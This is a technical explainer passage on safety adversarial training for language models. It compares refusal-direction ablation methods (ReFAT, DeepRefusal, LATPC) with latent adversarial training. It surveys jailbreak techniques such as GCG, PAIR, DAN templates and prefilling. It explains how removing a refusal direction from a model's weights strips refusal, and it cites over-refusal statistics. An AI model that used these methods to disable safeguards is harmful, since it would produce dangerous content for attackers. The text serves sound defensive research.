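# Refusal-direction ablation versus optimized latent perturbations in safety adversarial training

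## Refusal, hidden activations and adversarial training

Safety adversarial training fine-tunes a language model to refuse harmful requests even under attacks that push it to answer. In early versions, the attack was in the text of the prompt. Since 2024, several groups have instead perturbed the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. One family of methods does this by deleting a single "refusal direction", computed from averages over many prompts. The other, latent adversarial training (LAT), uses gradient descent to find a separate perturbation for each prompt.

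### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model that has only learned to predict text will follow a malicious instruction about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model, either on harmful requests paired with refusals, to make refusal more probable, or with reinforcement learning that favors the answers human raters preferred. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. OpenAI has since moved away from all-or-nothing refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, with a penalty that grows with the severity of an unsafe answer. The methods compared below take the older approach and train the model to refuse outright.

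A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Seven kinds recur in the evidence.

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appends a string of tokens to the request and optimizes it until the model is likely to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Gradients shortlist promising single-token swaps; the attacker tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.
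- PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has a second language model write a jailbreak, look at the reply and revise, often succeeding within a handful of queries.
- AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- Human-written templates are fixed texts collected from the internet, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts, into which the attacker pastes a request.
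- Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's own answer and letting it continue from there.
- CodeAttack recasts the request as a piece of code to complete. *CodeAttack* (2024) reports success rates above 80% on every model it covers, GPT-4 and Claude 2 among them.
- An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for the particular defense in front of them. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion broke every model they tried this way, on a set of 50 harmful requests, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024).

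GCG is a white-box attack, which requires the model's weights, while PAIR is a black-box attack, which only requires sending queries. But GCG suffixes optimized on one model often work on another, so they can also be used against models whose weights are unavailable. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models and tried several per request. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

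Ordinary refusal training mostly shapes the opening words of an answer, and prefilling exposes this weakness. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) supplied progressively longer harmful openings for answers to 100 harmful instructions, and the model continued the answer more often as the openings got longer. The paper also introduces DeepRefusal, one of the two main methods that train a model with its refusal direction removed.

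### How researchers score attacks and defenses

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered harmfully under an attack. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are attack prompts aimed at a harmful behavior $y$, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer at a length of $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for the defender. The judge is normally another language model. Theirs agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, and it counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even when, say, the malicious code contains errors. They also found that with older judges, which look for set phrases, a change in $T$ alone could move ASR by up to 30%. Differences of a few points between papers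 with different judges therefore mean very little.

The benchmark from Mazeika and colleagues, also called HarmBench, contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, with an official split between validation and test. AdvBench, the older set from Zou and colleagues, contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, but many of these are near-duplicates, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors after removing them.

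A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so a defense also needs a score for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) consists of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous on the surface ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe ones as contrasts. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The test is easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all 250 safe prompts properly, and introduces a far larger replacement of 80,000 automatically generated prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most models therefore achieved their safety partly by over-refusing,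 and a good XSTest score is weak evidence that a defense avoids this.

### The refusal direction

A transformer represents each token of its input as a long vector. The vector begins as the token's embedding, and every layer reads it and adds something to it, first from the attention component and then from a small feed-forward network (MLP):

$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}).$$

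Here $l$ is the layer index, and the attention component also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. This running vector is called the residual stream. All layers share it, so a change at one layer carries through to everything computed later.

Many researchers think that models store concepts as directions in this space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the idea for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that come between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$ they subtracted one average from the other:

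$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

This is the difference-in-means formula. It yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. To choose among them, the researchers used separate validation prompts to find the candidate that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible. Scaled to length one, the winner is the refusal direction $\hat r$. Directional ablation then removes it from an activation:

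$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

The product $\hat r^{\top}x$ is the component of $x$ along the refusal direction. The subtraction sets this component to zero and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged.

The researchers tested this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the refusal direction $\hat r$ at every layer and token lowered refusal rates and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The ablation can also be made permanent by editing the weights, which requires no gradient-based optimization or examples of harmful answers. On Qwen 7B, the edit reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.2% on HarmBench, close to the 79.5% for GCG,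 which optimizes a new suffix for every request. On Llama 2 7B, the edit's ASR was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it, and anyone who has the weights can omit the prompt.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) replicates the finding that removing a single direction breaks refusal. It reports that refusal fell from between 0.92 and 0.99 to between 0.02 and 0.06, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Later work disputes that there is only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to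 Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing ability or unclear requests. Removing one direction is therefore enough to break refusal in an ordinary chat model, but there may be other ways to break it. A defense trained only against that removal would leave those other ways open unless the training generalizes to them.

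### Adversarial training, and why it moved inside the model

Adversarial training came to language models from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defense in the form that later work has kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

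Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an input with correct output $y$, $L$ is the loss (a measure of the network's error), and $S$ is the set of disturbances the attacker may use, usually all those below a maximum size. The inner step looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network answers correctly despite that disturbance. Training alternates between the two steps.

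For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves $\delta$ back into the allowed set whenever it exceeds the limit. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good reason to trust PGD on the small image networks they studied, but it supports using PGD on a language model's residual stream only by analogy.

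The inner step is much harder with text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, as pixels can. The attacker has to search among combinations of tokens, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the suffix. GCG searches by trial and error guided by gradients, and Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes for one attack prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. That is too slow to repeat from scratch for every training batch, so their own method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves a few of them with several GCG steps before each weight update.

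R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it trained on, which succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. It helped much less against PAIR and other attacks that do not resemble GCG, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion broke it with a 100% success rate. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that R2D2 also often refused harmless requests when queried through its normal chat template, which earlier tests of its usefulness had left out.

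They proposed attacking the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input, instead of the words themselves. Embeddings are continuous, so the inner step is again plain gradient ascent, and each attack needed only ten iterations. In models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, this training also gave robustness to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which attack with prompts a user could type, though they tested on only 40 HarmBench requests. This transfer had been uncertain because no user could type the perturbations used in training. To save memory, they trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

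Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed the residual stream at a hidden layer. They reasoned that inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than text does, so a search there may trigger failures that no one has yet found a prompt for. They were not defending against someone with access to the activations. Many hidden states correspond to no possible input, and training against those may be wasted, so they reduced that risk by clipping the perturbed activations to the range seen in normal ones. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) then aimed the search at specific harmful answers.

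### One direction for all prompts, or a search for each

When the attack takes place in the residual stream, the inner step of adversarial training can either search for the worst perturbation for each prompt or ablate the shared refusal direction. Ablation is itself a perturbation, $\delta = -\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$, and takes less compute because it requires no search. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method called ReFAT on this ablation and argues that many kinds of jailbreak work by suppressing the same direction. If this is right, ablation imitates most attacks at once, and a separate search for each prompt is largely unnecessary. But if refusal can also fail in ways that the direction does not capture, a search may find failures that ablation would always miss.

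The attack in ReFAT, the best-known ablation method, changes during training, as optimized perturbations do. ReFAT recomputes its direction every four training steps from fresh samples of prompts, because the activations shift as the weights change. DeepRefusal uses a direction fixed before training. Xie and colleagues tried updating it during training but abandoned this because the updated direction was unstable and often no longer switched refusal on and off. At a given layer and moment in training, each method removes a single direction from all the prompts it disturbs.

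## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed

Ablation training pairs harmful requests with refusals, as ordinary refusal training does, but it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations while the model processes a request. The weights must then change until the model refuses anyway. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and a later variant called LATPC all work this way, but they differ in how they choose the direction, where they remove it and what they mean by removing it.

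### ReFAT step by step

Yu and colleagues start from a chat model that already refuses. They fine-tune it on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from XSTest, which are there to limit over-refusal. Training repeats these steps:

1. Every four updates, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data. Run them through the current model and record the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn.
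2. At each layer, subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. This gives one vector per layer.
3. With probability 0.5, remove each layer's vector from the activations of the harmful prompts in the current batch. The removal covers about the last 75% of the layers: 8 to 32 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and 7 to 28 in Gemma 7B.
4. Compute the loss on the refusals, add the loss on the harmless conversations, whose activations stay untouched, and update the weights.

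The loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-p\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x)-R)\big]\\
&-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x))\big]\\
&-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x))\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

$D_r$ contains the harmful requests with their refusals, and $D_u$ contains the harmless requests with helpful answers. $H(x)$ is the activations on prompt $x$, $R$ is the set of per-layer vectors, $f_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer $y$, and $p$ is the 0.5 from step 3. The top line rewards refusing with the direction removed. The middle line rewards refusing under normal conditions, because a model trained only on disturbed activations might do this less well. The bottom line keeps the model useful and penalizes the trivial solution of refusing everything.

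ReFAT replaces the worst-case perturbation $\delta$ in the min-max formula of adversarial training with $-R$, so it needs no inner search. It also skips the selection step of Arditi and colleagues and uses each layer's mean difference directly. This makes the vectors easy to refresh during training, but the procedure includes no check that they still control refusal as the weights change.

Yu and colleagues train small LoRA matrices in all linear layers for one pass over the data, because more passes tended to cause overfitting and raise the average attack success rate. They chose the removal probability and the range of layers in preliminary runs scored on 40 AdvBench prompts. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

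The published description is imprecise in places. The pseudocode computes the averages from the current batch, while the text describes a separate random sample. Gemma's batches of 8 are too small to supply 32 prompts of each kind, so only a separate sample would work there. The paper also defines $H(x)$ as the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn. Taken literally, the formula therefore perturbs only that token, although the text refers to the prompt's activations in general. These gaps make ReFAT harder to reimplement. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left it out of their comparison of defenses because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

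### Three operations called ablation

The largest gap concerns how the refusal direction is removed. Papers use "ablation" for at least three operations that give the same result only in special cases. A two-dimensional example shows how they differ.

Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation $h=(5,2)$ and the refusal direction is the unit vector $\hat r=(0.8,0.6)$. The component of $h$ along $\hat r$ is $0.8\cdot 5+0.6\cdot 2=5.2$. Suppose also that harmless prompts average 1.0 along this direction and the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is $r=3\hat r$, so harmful prompts average 4.0.

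| Operation | Formula | New activation | Component along $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting to zero | $h-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h$ | (0.84, −1.12) | 0 |
| Projecting, then restoring the harmless mean | $h-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h+1.0\,\hat r$ | (1.64, −0.52) | 1.0 |
| Subtracting the mean difference | $h-3\,\hat r$ | (2.6, 0.2) | 2.2 |

All three operations change only the activation's component along the refusal direction. Each projection sets that component to a fixed value for every harmful prompt (0 for one, 1.0 for the other), whatever it was before. Subtraction lowers it by 3 for every harmful prompt, so the differences between prompts remain. A milder prompt that started at 3.6 would end at 0.6, while the one in the table ends at 2.2. Subtraction moves the average for harmful prompts to the harmless mean (4.0 − 3 = 1.0), but the most blatantly harmful prompts still end up above it.

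Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero is the same as restoring the harmless mean only when harmless prompts average zero along that direction. Yu and colleagues plotted the activations and found this roughly true of Gemma 2B but not of Llama 3 8B, whose harmless prompts are well away from zero. In a model like Llama 3 8B, zeroing the component may not stop the model from refusing, and it may produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. Zeroing the direction significantly reduced performance in small early experiments, so their formal definition of ablation restores the harmless mean.

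Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make the general argument. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their point is that the strength of a concept such as refusal has to be measured from a reference point, which need not be the origin. They propose the edit

$$v' = v-\hat r\hat r^{\top}v+\hat r\hat r^{\top}\mu^{-}+\alpha r,$$

where $\mu^{-}$ is the mean activation on harmless prompts and $r$ the mean difference. With $\alpha=0$ the edited activations have the harmless mean along the direction, and with $\alpha=1$ the harmful mean. Their most striking case is Hermes Eagle, a chat model with a recurrent architecture (RWKV) instead of a transformer. They asked it to create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With the component set to zero, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. With the harmless mean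 restored, it produced fluent instructions.

That is an extreme case, and plain projection often works. Arditi and colleagues used it on Llama 3 8B and got coherent harmful answers, though they had selected their single vector partly because removing it changed little else. So an off-center model doesn't necessarily break under projection to zero. The risk is that projection no longer faithfully imitates the effect of a harmless-looking prompt, which is what a jailbreak would have to produce.

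Zeroing the refusal component can cause a problem in training that doesn't arise when someone ablates a finished model. ReFAT leaves harmless prompts untouched, so if it set the component to exactly zero on harmful prompts while it stayed near 1.0 on harmless ones, the model could learn to refuse whenever the component is unnaturally low. That would lower the training loss but wouldn't protect against a jailbreak that moves the component to 1.0. Restoring the component to its harmless mean largely removes this shortcut, as does subtraction.

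It isn't clear which operation ReFAT uses in training. Yu and colleagues write that they omit the restored mean during training because computing it was slow and brought little improvement. Omitting it leaves projection to zero. But the loss and the pseudocode both use $H(x)-R$, where $R$ contains the full mean differences, which is subtraction. Subtraction would also explain why restoring the mean helped so little, since subtraction already moves harmful prompts to the harmless mean on average. Yu and colleagues later attack the trained models with the version of ablation that restores the mean, so on either reading the attack differs from the operation used in training.

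Subtraction also poses a problem for anyone reimplementing the method, because its effect accumulates when repeated, while projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. If the next layer left the example activation unchanged and had the same mean difference, the first subtraction would reduce the component from 5.2 to 2.2, and the second would reduce it to −0.8. ReFAT intervenes at 25 consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B, and the pseudocode has no step to prevent this overshoot.

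### DeepRefusal: one tested direction, removed at random

Xie and colleagues, also working with Llama 3 8B, simply project the refusal direction to zero. Before training, they use the addition and ablation tests from Arditi and colleagues to choose the best direction, which they then use at every layer. They reason that a tested vector is sure to be the refusal direction, so removing it should do less damage to other concepts.

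What changes from batch to batch is where the removal happens. For each layer $l$ the training code draws a random switch $Q_l$, and for each token $t$ at that layer another switch $M_{l,t}$. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The activation becomes

$$h_t^{(l)\prime}=h_t^{(l)}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h_t^{(l)}.$$

The algorithm removes the direction only when both switches are 1. With $p=0.5$, the value Xie and colleagues settled on, this happens for a quarter of all layer-token combinations. The algorithm also draws separate switches for the attention and MLP outputs, before these join the residual stream.

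A removal probability of one quarter per layer affects nearly every token. In a 32-layer model, the chance that no layer removes the direction from a given token's residual stream is $0.75^{32}$, or about 1 in 10,000. After each removal, the component stays at zero until a later layer writes it back. The random pattern therefore mainly varies which tokens still carry the signal and how many layers the model has left to restore it. Xie and colleagues describe the goal as making the model rebuild its refusal mechanism from a jailbroken state.

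The other ingredient is a harmful beginning to the answer. Some training examples contain a harmful request followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to continue with a refusal. Xie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens, so a prefix of this length takes the model just past the point where refusal training normally has its effect. The idea and its weight in the loss come from earlier work by Qi and colleagues on making safety training reach deeper into the answer. The full objective is

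$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x',\,y'_{<k};\,h')\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,h')\big],\qquad \alpha=0.2.$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer, $x'$ is a harmful request, $y'_{<k}$ is the opening of a harmful answer, and $y$ is the desired answer. The right-hand term covers requests without a prefix: harmless ones with helpful answers and, according to the list of training data, harmful ones with refusals. The disturbed activations $h'$ appear in both terms, so as written, DeepRefusal also removes the direction from harmless prompts, which ReFAT does not disturb. This prevents the shortcut described above, because a missing component no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also trains the model to give helpful answers while its activations are disturbed.

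Xie and colleagues train on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, again with LoRA. DeepRefusal uses prefixes and ablation together, so a good result doesn't by itself show that ablation helps. This is especially true for prefilling attacks, which the prefixes directly imitate.

### LATPC: subtracting only the stable coordinates

ReFAT treats all coordinates of the mean difference as equally important. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, object that many of them may have little to do with safety. Their method, LATPC, pairs 128 harmful with 128 harmless prompts at each step and computes the difference in activation for every pair. It then keeps the 30% of coordinates in which this difference varies least from pair to pair. With $\hat D_l$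 for the mean difference at layer $l$ and $M_l$ for a mask that is 1 on the kept coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the attack is

$$\hat H^{l}=H^{l}-\lambda\,M_l\odot\hat D_l,\qquad \lambda=0.6.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. LATPC subtracts a scaled-down refusal direction in selected coordinates, and only at a few layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 3 8B). The rest of the training resembles ReFAT's, in that the model learns to refuse harmful requests under attack and also trains normally on harmless data.

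In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference is $3\hat r=(2.4,1.8)$. If only the first coordinate is stable, LATPC subtracts $0.6\cdot 2.4=1.44$ from that coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, giving (3.56, 2). The component along $\hat r$ falls only from 5.2 to about 4.0. The perpendicular component also changes, which doesn't happen under any of the three operations in the table. LATPC therefore moves the activation much less along the refusal direction than ReFAT does, and partly in a different direction.

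The stable coordinates are not necessarily the ones that matter for safety, although Yi and colleagues suggest they are. Their criterion uses variance and ignores the size of the mean, so a coordinate that hardly ever differs between harmful and harmless prompts would pass easily while carrying no signal. The paper's descriptions of the rule are also contradictory. In the method section, the coordinates with the lowest variance are selected, but a later comparison of selection strategies describes choosing those with the highest variability.

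LATPC's other addition deals with over-refusal and works after training, while the model is in use. Yi and colleagues plotted activations before and after adversarial training. Before it, harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous lay among the ordinary harmless ones. Afterwards they had drifted to a region between harmless and harmful, and the model refused more of them. The correction moves such prompts back. For each layer, a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ estimates the probability $P=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}h+b)$ that a prompt is of this dangerous-sounding kind. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $P_0$ close to zero, the system shifts the activation by the smallest amount that brings $P$ down to the threshold:

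$$\tilde h=h+\frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0)-w^{\top}h-b}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Yi and colleagues argue that the correction affects only harmless prompts that the model would wrongly refuse. The classifier's training data doesn't guarantee this, because it contains ordinary harmless prompts and dangerous-sounding harmless ones, but no truly harmful ones. A harmful prompt could easily look more like the dangerous-sounding group, and the system would then push it toward the harmless region too, much as a jailbreak does. In their tests, the correction lowered the success of one attack on Llama 3 8B but raised it on Mistral 7B. The correction also makes LATPC a different kind of defense from ReFAT and DeepRefusal, whose trained models need no intervention when they answer.

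### What the model can learn from this

Removing the refusal direction removes the most obvious sign that a request is harmful, but other signs remain. In the example, the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat r$ is the same after all three operations in the table. A real residual stream has thousands of perpendicular dimensions, and some of them carry information about what the user is asking for. Gradient descent can lower the loss by teaching the model to use that information to refuse.

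Each method leaves the model different ways to keep or restore the refusal signal. ReFAT doesn't remove the refusal direction in the first quarter of the layers, so these layers can copy its content into other dimensions before the removal begins. If the removal affects only the last token of the user's turn, later tokens can also attend to earlier tokens whose activations are intact. In DeepRefusal, a layer that escapes the removal can detect from the remaining signals that the request is harmful and write the refusal component back into the residual stream.

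The trained models' answers show signs of such a change. Yu and colleagues ablated the direction in Llama 3 8B before and after ReFAT. The original model opened cheerfully and then explained how to steal someone's identity. The ReFAT model opened almost as cheerfully ("The old 'don't do this' alert!") but then declined. The ablation still changed the style of the opening, but it no longer made the model comply.

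The new signals also have limits. Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT model by shifting it into Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction, and suggest using more varied prompts. The model can also rely on surface features such as alarming words, which would be consistent with the drift of harmless prompts in LATPC. All three methods therefore include harmless prompts that sound dangerous in their training data.

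Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed may give it several independent ways to refuse, or it may only move its single weak point. Coalson and Hong argue that ReFAT and DeepRefusal only harden the existing mechanism. In each of their own method's ten rounds, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed together. On Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions at once after training raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a version that removed only the newest direction in each round. That model learned several directions that could each trigger refusal, but ablating them one after another raised the share of harmful requests it answered to 97%.

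This comparison is the best available evidence on what removing one direction at a time can teach a model, though it is indirect. The weaker version differs from ReFAT and DeepRefusal in that it trains in long rounds and finds its directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. But as in ReFAT, a direction becomes available again once training moves on to the next, and this is probably the feature that matters. DeepRefusal only removes its original direction, so a replacement that forms during training is never removed. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both encourage a model to develop at least one other way of recognizing harm, but do little to encourage many.

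The wording of the refusals may matter too. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied only one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and traced its refusal direction to the training signal from the first word of each refusal. When refusals start the same way, the training updates concentrate in a few dimensions, which makes refusal easy to ablate. Fine-tuning on synthetic refusals with varied openings could spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove, even without ablation during training. The ReFAT model answers plain harmful requests with the same stock phrase as the original Llama, so training on such uniform refusals could concentrate the new refusal mechanism in a few dimensions again.

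## Training a model against perturbations optimized for each prompt

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a perturbation to the model's activations instead of removing a part chosen in advance. The search can use any dimension of the residual stream, including those that an ablation-trained model might use for a replacement refusal signal. It requires several extra passes through the model for every batch, and the resulting perturbations depend on the training code's definition of failure.

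### Untargeted perturbations

For text generation, the inner step in the method of Casper and colleagues looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;-\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big).$$

As before, $H(x)$ is the activations on prompt $x$, and $f_\theta$ is the probability of an answer. The desired answer is $y$, and the maximum length of the perturbation is $\epsilon$.

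This search is untargeted because it only has to make the desired answer $y$ unlikely. If $y$ is a refusal, a perturbation can succeed by making the model produce a harmful answer, an irrelevant sentence or nonsense. Learning to refuse under a perturbation that would otherwise produce nonsense may not help much against jailbreaks, which succeed only if the model gives a coherent harmful answer.

Casper and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to prevent failures that nobody had foreseen, so they had no examples of bad answers to aim at. They attacked one layer, which they chose by trial and error. In transformers, a fairly early layer worked best, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. As a control, they trained other models under random perturbations of the same size, which separates the benefit of optimizing the perturbations from the benefit of adding noise.

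In image classification, LAT gave the best available trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar types of attack. In classifying whether a text describes someone being injured, it beat embedding-level training by only about 1%. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted.

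### One step of targeted training

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the search a specific harmful answer $\tilde y$ to aim for. The basic targeted objective is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log f_\theta\big(\tilde y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big).$$

For jailbreak defense they added a term that also pushes the model away from the refusal $y$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}=-\log f_\theta\big(\tilde y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big)-\log\Big(1-f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big)\Big).$$

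Each training example therefore needs a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The language model Mistral 7B wrote the requests from AdvBench examples, Zephyr 7B (a version of Mistral tuned to be helpful) answered them, and Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the refusals. For variety, the researchers grouped similar requests and kept one from each group.

One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the request through the model with a perturbation $\delta$ added to the residual stream at the prompt's tokens.
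2. Compute $\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$ on the two stored answers. With the weights frozen, move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back to that length. Repeat.
3. Freeze $\delta$ and update the weights with the roles of the two answers swapped, so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely:

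$$\mathcal L_{\text{defense}}=-\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big)-\log\Big(1-f_\theta\big(\tilde y\mid x,\,H(x)+\delta\big)\Big).$$

4. In the same update, include a loss on harmless requests, whose activations stay undisturbed.

The perturbation covers only the prompt because the inner step optimizes it toward a harmful answer, while the outer step trains the model to refuse. If it also covered the answer, a change fitted to the fifth word of the harmful answer would be applied to an unrelated word of the refusal. Perturbing the prompt still affects the whole answer, since every later token attends to the prompt. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that repairing only the last token in text classifiers is generally not enough, because attention brings in the disturbance from earlier tokens.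 They also estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

### A search with two steps

The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the limit is $\epsilon=2$ and each step multiplies the gradient by 1.5. The perturbation starts at zero.

The first gradient of the attack loss is $(0.6,0.8)$. Moving against it gives

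$$\delta=(0,0)-1.5\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(-0.9,-1.2).$$

This has length 1.5, which is within the limit, so it stands. The model now runs again with this perturbation in place, and the gradient has changed to $(0,1)$. The second step gives

$$\delta=(-0.9,-1.2)-1.5\cdot(0,1)=(-0.9,-2.7).$$

Its length is $\sqrt{0.81+7.29}\approx2.85$. Multiplying it by $2/2.85$ gives about $(-0.63,-1.90)$, which has length 2 and the same direction.

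Consider the harmful prompt from the ablation example, with activation $(5,2)$ and refusal direction $\hat r=(0.8,0.6)$. The perturbed activation is about $(4.37,0.10)$, which reduces the component along $\hat r$ from 5.2 to about 3.6. The perturbation also moves the activation by about 1.1 at right angles to $\hat r$, which none of the three ablation operations does. Those operations shift this activation by between 3 and 5.2, so a search with a limit of 2 couldn't reproduce any of them. LAT can therefore cover ablation as a special case only if the limit is large enough.

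### Layers, limits and harmless data

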